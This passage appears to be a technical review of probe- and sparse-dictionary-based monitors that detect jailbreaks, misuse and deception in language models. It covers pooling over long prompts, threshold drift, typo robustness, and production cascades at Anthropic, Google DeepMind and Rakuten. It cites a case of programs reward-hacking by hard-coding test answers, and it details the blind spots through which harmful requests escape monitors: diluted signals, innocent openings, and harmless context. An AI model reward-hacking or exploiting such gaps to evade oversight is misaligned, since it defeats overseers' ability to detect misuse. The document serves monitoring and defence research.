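The study mainly aimed to edit the features, by amplifying those a language model labelled as signs of a fault and removing those it labelled as distractions. Editing raised the AUROC from 0.8724 to 0.8857 when the reconstruction error was kept, but when the error was omitted the AUROC was only 0.8551, lower than the unedited detector's score. De Santis and colleagues kept the error in their main method because a new fault may look nothing like the examples used to train the dictionary. The same reasoning applies to new kinds of misuse.

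### No direct test on deception

No published experiment appears to have trained an error probe on lies and honest answers and then tested whether adding e improves a probe on z or ĥ. In a similar experiment on misuse, Bricken and colleagues found that adding an error classifier's output to their feature classifier closed its gap with raw activations. For deception, comparisons of probes on h and z give only indirect evidence. Moustafa and colleagues' probes for Gemma 2 27B averaged 0.77 on both, which suggests that e would have added little on those datasets.

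The closest result on the error itself suggests the opposite. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied a published deception probe for Qwen3 8B to computer programs. Some programs solved the task, while others cheated by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, so they passed those tests but failed hidden ones. Apart from a constant, a linear probe's score is the sum of w·ĥ, from the reconstruction, and w·e, from the error.

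The probe's margin on the raw activations was 3.84. The reconstruction contributed only 1.00 of this (26%), and the reconstruction error contributed the other 2.84.

Removing features confirmed that the probe relied mostly on something outside the dictionary, so using the features to explain the probe would have missed most of what drove it. When the researchers deleted the contributions of the 50 features that best accounted for the probe's output, 32.7% of its verdicts changed when it read reconstructions, but only 2.1% changed when it read raw activations.

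However, the split does not show that a code monitor would miss the cheating, because Tiwari and colleagues used a probe trained on h and did not retrain it on ĥ or e. A reconstruction that keeps 26% of the margin may still rank every cheating program above every honest one. Part of the margin in e could also be an offset shared by both kinds of program, which would raise the scores without helping to separate them. To find out, one could train probes on ĥ, on e and on both, using the same programs as examples.

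A signal found by such probes might not be one the model uses. In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and studied a probe for true and false statements. Deleting the 16 features whose directions best matched the probe changed 6.1% of the model's answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 features that both matched the probe well and strongly affected the model's output. A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies a lie, even if the signal doesn't cause it. But a signal that plays no part in the behaviour may be more likely to disappear when the situation changes.

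The two models that deny a hidden goal in identical words, one truthfully and one falsely, would be ideal for an error test, because text length and vocabulary could not explain a probe's success. Researchers would still need to check the norm and use a dictionary that reconstructs both models about equally well. Otherwise, an error probe could learn which model the dictionary reconstructs less well.

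### Detecting with activations, explaining with features

An operator can avoid much of the problem by not using the dictionary for detection. Rahman proposes a two-stage monitor called InterpGuard. A linear probe reads the raw activations of every prompt and flags suspicious ones. The dictionary then runs only on the flagged prompts, listing their most active features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features.

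With this design, a poor dictionary cannot cause a missed jailbreak. It also takes less compute, because most prompts never pass through the dictionary. A poor dictionary can still make the explanation misleading. The features account for w·ĥ, so if most of the score comes from w·e, the list of features may look convincing but have little to do with the alarm. For the Qwen code probe, about three-quarters of the margin would go unexplained.

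The 98% figure does not show whether the explanations are right. A feature for dangerous chemicals would probably also be active when a student asks how nerve agents were banned. If the probe wrongly flagged that question, the feature would make the mistake look justified. It would be more informative to measure how often safety-related features appear in false alarms. An operator could also report the share of each score that comes from e, which takes one extra multiplication per alarm. The reviewer could then see when the listed features explain little of the score.

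### The size of the error as an alarm

If a dictionary has learned to reconstruct ordinary text, an unusually large reconstruction error might be a warning sign. A detector based on this error would need no examples of misuse, so it could be useful against new kinds of attack. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such a detector, a small autoencoder trained only on safe inputs that treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of attack. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that dictionary errors grow as inputs move further from the training distribution.

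*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested the idea on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. Chen, Kur and colleagues trained dictionaries on activations from about 206,000 safe examples per model, sorted those examples into clusters, and learned which features were needed to reconstruct each cluster's members. To score a new activation, they assigned it to the nearest cluster and reconstructed it using only that cluster's features, with small adjustments to the dictionary for some models. The score is the length of the reconstruction error.

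The error-based detector's average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.909. That is impressive for a detector built without harmful examples, though supervised linear probes scored between 0.972 and 0.993. The gap was wider at a realistic threshold of 5% false alarms, where the error-based detector caught 45% to 72% of the harmful examples and the probes caught more than 90%.

The bigger weakness appeared when the researchers added harmless text from two sources the detector had not seen: sentence-completion questions about everyday situations and ordinary requests for help. Across six models, the AUROC fell to between 0.308 and 0.476. Error size was measuring how unfamiliar the text was to the dictionary, so the new harmless text usually looked more suspicious than the harmful text.

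Chen and colleagues fixed this by using labelled examples to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. With 2% of the harmful and unfamiliar harmless examples, along with a larger number of familiar safe ones, the AUROC rose to between 0.978 and 0.992. This works because harmful text and unfamiliar harmless text fall mostly into different clusters, so the detector can learn which clusters are likely to be harmful. But 2% of this dataset is roughly 6,000 harmful examples. With only about ten labelled examples each of harmful and unfamiliar harmless text, the AUROC was between 0.645 and 0.824. The test text also came from the same sources as the labelled text, so harmless text from a new source could bring the false alarms back.

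Even familiar kinds of text can trigger false alarms if the operator sets the threshold using the dictionary's training data. *SurvAD* (2026) reports a similar problem in an image-reconstruction model tested on normal images. The 99.9th percentile of each image's error map averaged 8.4 for training images and 22.3 for held-out ones, so a threshold based on the training images would flag many normal products. Language-model dictionaries train on far more data and probably memorise less of it, but the threshold should still come from text that the dictionary has never seen. The same gap could distort an error probe's results if the dictionary's training data included one class of examples and not the other.

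An alarm based on error size can also miss anomalies. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proved that a linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct points arbitrarily far from its training data. Suppose all the normal data lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (10, 10). The autoencoder learns to keep the position along the diagonal and discard everything else. The point (1,000, 1,000) is far from the training data but has zero reconstruction error, while the point (5, 6) is much closer and has a positive error.

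They found similar failures in nonlinear autoencoders. After training one on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, they searched for an image unlike these that it could still reconstruct well. They found one with a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. They built this image on purpose, and such failures did not appear in every training run. But an operator who has only normal data cannot tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail on a future anomaly.

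Sparse dictionaries share this weakness because they build activations out of reusable parts. A phishing email may combine familiar features for banks, deadlines and polite requests, and the dictionary could then reconstruct it with little error. Adding phishing emails to the dictionary's training data would reduce the error further. That would probably help a code probe, which needs features for the misuse it is meant to detect, but it would make error size less useful as an alarm.

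## Evidence from monitors built for production use

Companies that monitor real traffic face conditions that most laboratory comparisons leave out. They often have to train their monitors on synthetic examples because real ones are private or rare. They must choose an alarm threshold before they see the traffic, and some prompts are hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described read raw activations, so a dictionary cannot have caused their misses. But a detector for personal data at Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, reads a dictionary's code.

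### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent and filter them out before any further processing. Because training on customers' real data would have defeated this purpose, the developers trained the detector on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested it on real ones. They cared most about recall, the share of personal items the detector finds.

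Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system, in which a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. A dictionary of 32,768 features encodes the model's activations at layer 12, and a classifier then labels each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. For comparison, the developers trained classifiers on the raw activations and attention probes on both the raw and the encoded activations. They also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

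On real messages, the code probe had higher recall than the raw probe and both attention probes, and its performance dropped less from synthetic to real text. DeBERTa tied with the code probe when a detection had to match an item's exact boundaries, and did better when covering half of the item's tokens was enough.

In the report, the code probe had an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to find the personal data. This is a good argument for reading activations instead of prompting a small model, but a raw probe has the same advantage over prompting, so the comparison doesn't favor the code probe over a raw one.

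Since the code contains nothing missing from the raw activations, the raw probe must have failed to use information available in its input. The choice of classifier may partly explain this. The main probes on both the code and the raw activations used decision trees, which compare one number at a time with a cut-off. This method suits dictionary features, each of which may stand for a concept, better than raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many numbers. The developers also tried logistic regression, which does not have this limitation, but found that trees worked better. Goodfire offers other explanations, including an unusually large gap between training and real data, a small dictionary, and the use of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. In a test on synthetic data, the code probe's advantage disappeared when all the text was English.

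Goodfire sells interpretability work, and its staff wrote the report with the client's staff, so both companies had an interest in a good result. They did publish DeBERTa's scores, even though the comparison does not favor the dictionary. The result is credible evidence that a code can be good enough for a working product. It is little evidence about detecting deception, because a lie, unlike a phone number, may not be visible in the text.

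### Compression over tokens

Rakuten's detector labels each token separately, but a misuse monitor usually needs one label for the whole prompt. Pooling the tokens into that label can lose far more than a dictionary does.

Suppose a probe scores 5 harmful tokens at 4 and the other 995 tokens of a prompt at 0. The mean is 20/1,000 = 0.02 and the maximum is 4. A moving average falls between them. It can be a plain average over a sliding window, or an exponential average, which blends each new score s into a running value m:

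new m = α·s + (1 − α)·old m

The monitor then takes the highest value of the moving average. The table also includes a harmless prompt in which one token scores 4 by chance.

| Pooling rule | 5 harmful tokens in a row | 5 harmful tokens far apart | 1 chance spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, if benign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest 16-token average | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
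| Highest exponential average, α = 0.5 | 3.9 | 2 | 2 |

The maximum never dilutes the harmful tokens, but it cannot distinguish them from the chance spike. This gets worse with length. If each benign token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a benign prompt of n tokens raises a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but would miss weaker signals. Moving averages suppress isolated spikes, but also signals from harmful tokens that are far apart.

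#### Very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured these effects using requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests buried in large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
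|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest exponential average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention pooling, run with the maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention pooling in 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Attention pooling is supposed to pick out the important tokens. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, it gave the one important token 96% of the weight. With 900,000 tokens and the same learned vectors, that token would get 2.4%, because the small weights of all the others add up. The pooled score would fall from 9.6 to 0.24.

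Replacing attention pooling with the maximum eliminated the missed attacks without changing the training, so the activations must have contained a signal that the pooling lost. But the maximum also flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts. Using the highest-scoring 10-token window avoided most errors of both kinds. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

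These error rates also depend on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues chose using short prompts. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, which favours high thresholds. A lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks that the first probe missed.

Even with better pooling, the windowed probe, which was selected for further tests, missed 26% of attacks that began innocently and turned harmful over several messages.

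#### Averages and repeated evidence

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe scores the conversation as the model writes, so each score depends only on the text so far. In training, the probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens, which prevents one odd token from getting a whole exchange flagged. In use, the system uses an exponential average instead because that requires storing only one number.

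Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start innocently. Anthropic's training method therefore gives the most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score the innocent opening as harmless without a large penalty. Removing either this weighting or the averaging let more attacks through.

The probe also reads every layer of the model. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, it missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Most of the dictionary experiments used a single layer, so even their raw probes may have missed useful information. Anthropic's test cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how the probe would handle prompts as long as Gemini's.

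False alarms can persist even with averaging. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that a few technical terms could make a harmless biology discussion look dangerous. They trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, with a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, these probes caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than earlier methods, an increase that would, for example, raise a detection rate of 60% to about 81%. AUROC started at 0.974, so it had much less room to improve.

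Using eight windows protects less against isolated spikes than it appears to, because the windows overlap. A single spike appears in 16 windows and can fill all eight places. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore account for part of the improvement.

#### No pooling rule wins everywhere

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that probes checking text for compliance with rules reached an AUROC of 0.952, averaged over 20 domains, when they used the last token. The AUROC was 0.932 with the mean over the response alone, 0.885 with the maximum over tokens, and 0.853 with the mean over all tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of false statements by models, max pooling outperformed mean pooling in all twelve comparisons. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues got the best results with attention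 pooling and two kinds of average, and consistently poor results with the last token.

Part of the disagreement comes from where the evidence for each task appears. McKenzie and colleagues looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, and judging that often requires the whole conversation. Training matters too. The maximum lost up to 0.10 AUROC in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), but that experiment applied a direction learned at the last token to every other token. The hallucination study learned its features for pooling, which made the maximum more likely to work well.

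### When the text or the model changes

A monitor can also get worse when the text it reads changes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts, altering an average of 3.3 characters, mostly near the end. They used a raw linear probe to detect malicious prompts at the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4% with them.

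A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of that. The researchers therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and retrained the probe to read at the end of it. This probe caught 98.7% of the malicious prompts despite the typos. Retraining the probe on text with typos, without moving it, brought detection back to 93.8%, so most of the signal was still present at the original token in a form that the first probe could not read.

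Pooling helped probes withstand typos near the end of a message. Those that combined scores from the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, probes that used attention pooling or the maximum score lost about 4 points, while the last-token probe lost 7. A small neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 17, probably because a plain average cannot give damaged tokens less weight.

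Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained linear probes on sparse autoencoder codes to recognise harmful prompts in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then altered the prompts in six ways, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or changing the format. AUROC stayed above 0.90 throughout, yet 4.2% to 9.5% of the verdicts changed. In all 27 dictionaries they examined, changes to the context or format shifted the features more than small edits to punctuation or wording did.

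When Mei and Ma reset about 20 features per prompt to their original values, about 72% of the probe's errors on altered prompts disappeared. They did not test a probe on the raw activations from the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the dictionary caused the shifts in those features or passed on changes already present in the activations.

#### Successor models and thresholds

Developers also replace their models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained raw probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a distilled reasoning model that had learned from text written by a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts used in training, and by −0.015 to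 +0.053 on prompts from another source.

Thresholds were much less dependable. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of unsafe prompts in the training collection, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those in the other collection. On the original base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled successors, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

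A simple calculation shows how a threshold can fail while the ranking stays intact. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is then 0.983. A threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones. The AUROC stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount, but the errors do not:

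| Shift in all scores | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 0.04% |
| None | 75% | 1% |
| +1 | 95% | 9% |

An operator can correct such a shift by setting a new threshold, but that cannot restore a signal that compression has removed. The high false-positive rates on alarming but benign prompts are harder to fix, because the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. Training the probes on more such prompts might help.

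Resetting a threshold requires fresh data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a method that sets the threshold at one of the highest scores in a sample of harmless cases and calculates how high the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be. If the threshold is the highest score, an operator needs 299 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 6,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.05%. This guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes.

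None of these experiments compared raw and code probes on the changed text, so they cannot measure how much information compression loses. To measure that, researchers would have to retrain both probes on the new text or model and compare their scores. A new model does create some risk of real loss. Tsatsos cites a finding that dictionaries trained on base models reconstruct the activations of chat models 7% to 8% worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) therefore recommends tying each dictionary to the exact model version it was tested on.

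### Cascades and the cases nobody reviews

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Reading every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs the probe on every conversation and sends only some of them to the second model.

Anthropic's system escalates an exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 when the probe's score passes a threshold. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the system needs about 40 times less computation than running their earlier classifier on every exchange.

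Google DeepMind's version dismisses cases that score below one threshold, flags those above a higher one, and asks a language model about the rest. It sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though Kramár and colleagues caution that the margins of error are wide.

The savings come from trusting the probe's low scores. Suppose the first stage escalates 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those. The cascade then catches 855. Of the 145 that it misses, the second stage never saw 100. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 900. As *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out, the shares caught at each stage multiply:

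share caught = share escalated × share of those caught by the second stage

If the two stages err independently, their false-alarm rates also multiply, which makes the design attractive. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless cases and the second flags 1% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05%.

McKenzie and colleagues found that harmless context could lower a probe's score, which can let a harmful request escape review. In one example, a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary also asked how to harass people in the street. Their cascade reviews the cases whose scores are closest to the median, assuming that these are the most uncertain. That was reasonable in their tests, where half of the conversations were high-stakes. In traffic where only one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median falls among harmless conversations, so most of the reviews would be wasted.

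Other ways of choosing which cases to escalate have the same gap. *D²-Monitor* (2026), designed for models that write by repeatedly refining a whole text, escalates a case when the first probe is uncertain at many of the steps. It would still not escalate a case where the probe is confidently wrong at every step.

Operators can send more cases to the second stage by lowering the first stage's threshold. The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' study caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it did much better at rates of 20% to 40%. Those higher rates may be tolerable when a false alarm only uses some computation.

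The missed cases are also hard to count. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the first stage escalates 55,000 exchanges but misses 10 of the harmful ones. Checking 10,000 of the unescalated exchanges at random would find 0.1 harmful ones on average. Operators therefore have to rely largely on collections of known attacks, which may not resemble the misuse that their monitor misses.

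A dictionary's position in the cascade matters a great deal. If a code probe is the first stage and the dictionary drops the signal for some kind of misuse, those cases never reach a later stage that could have detected them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* advises using dictionary features only to route cases to closer review, and never acting on a feature's absence. A cascade that stops when a code probe's score is low breaks the second rule. An operator could follow both rules by letting a raw probe choose cases for review and using dictionary features only to add more. If the raw probe escalated 90% of harmful requests and the features caught 30% of the remainder, 93% of harmful requests would reach the second stage.
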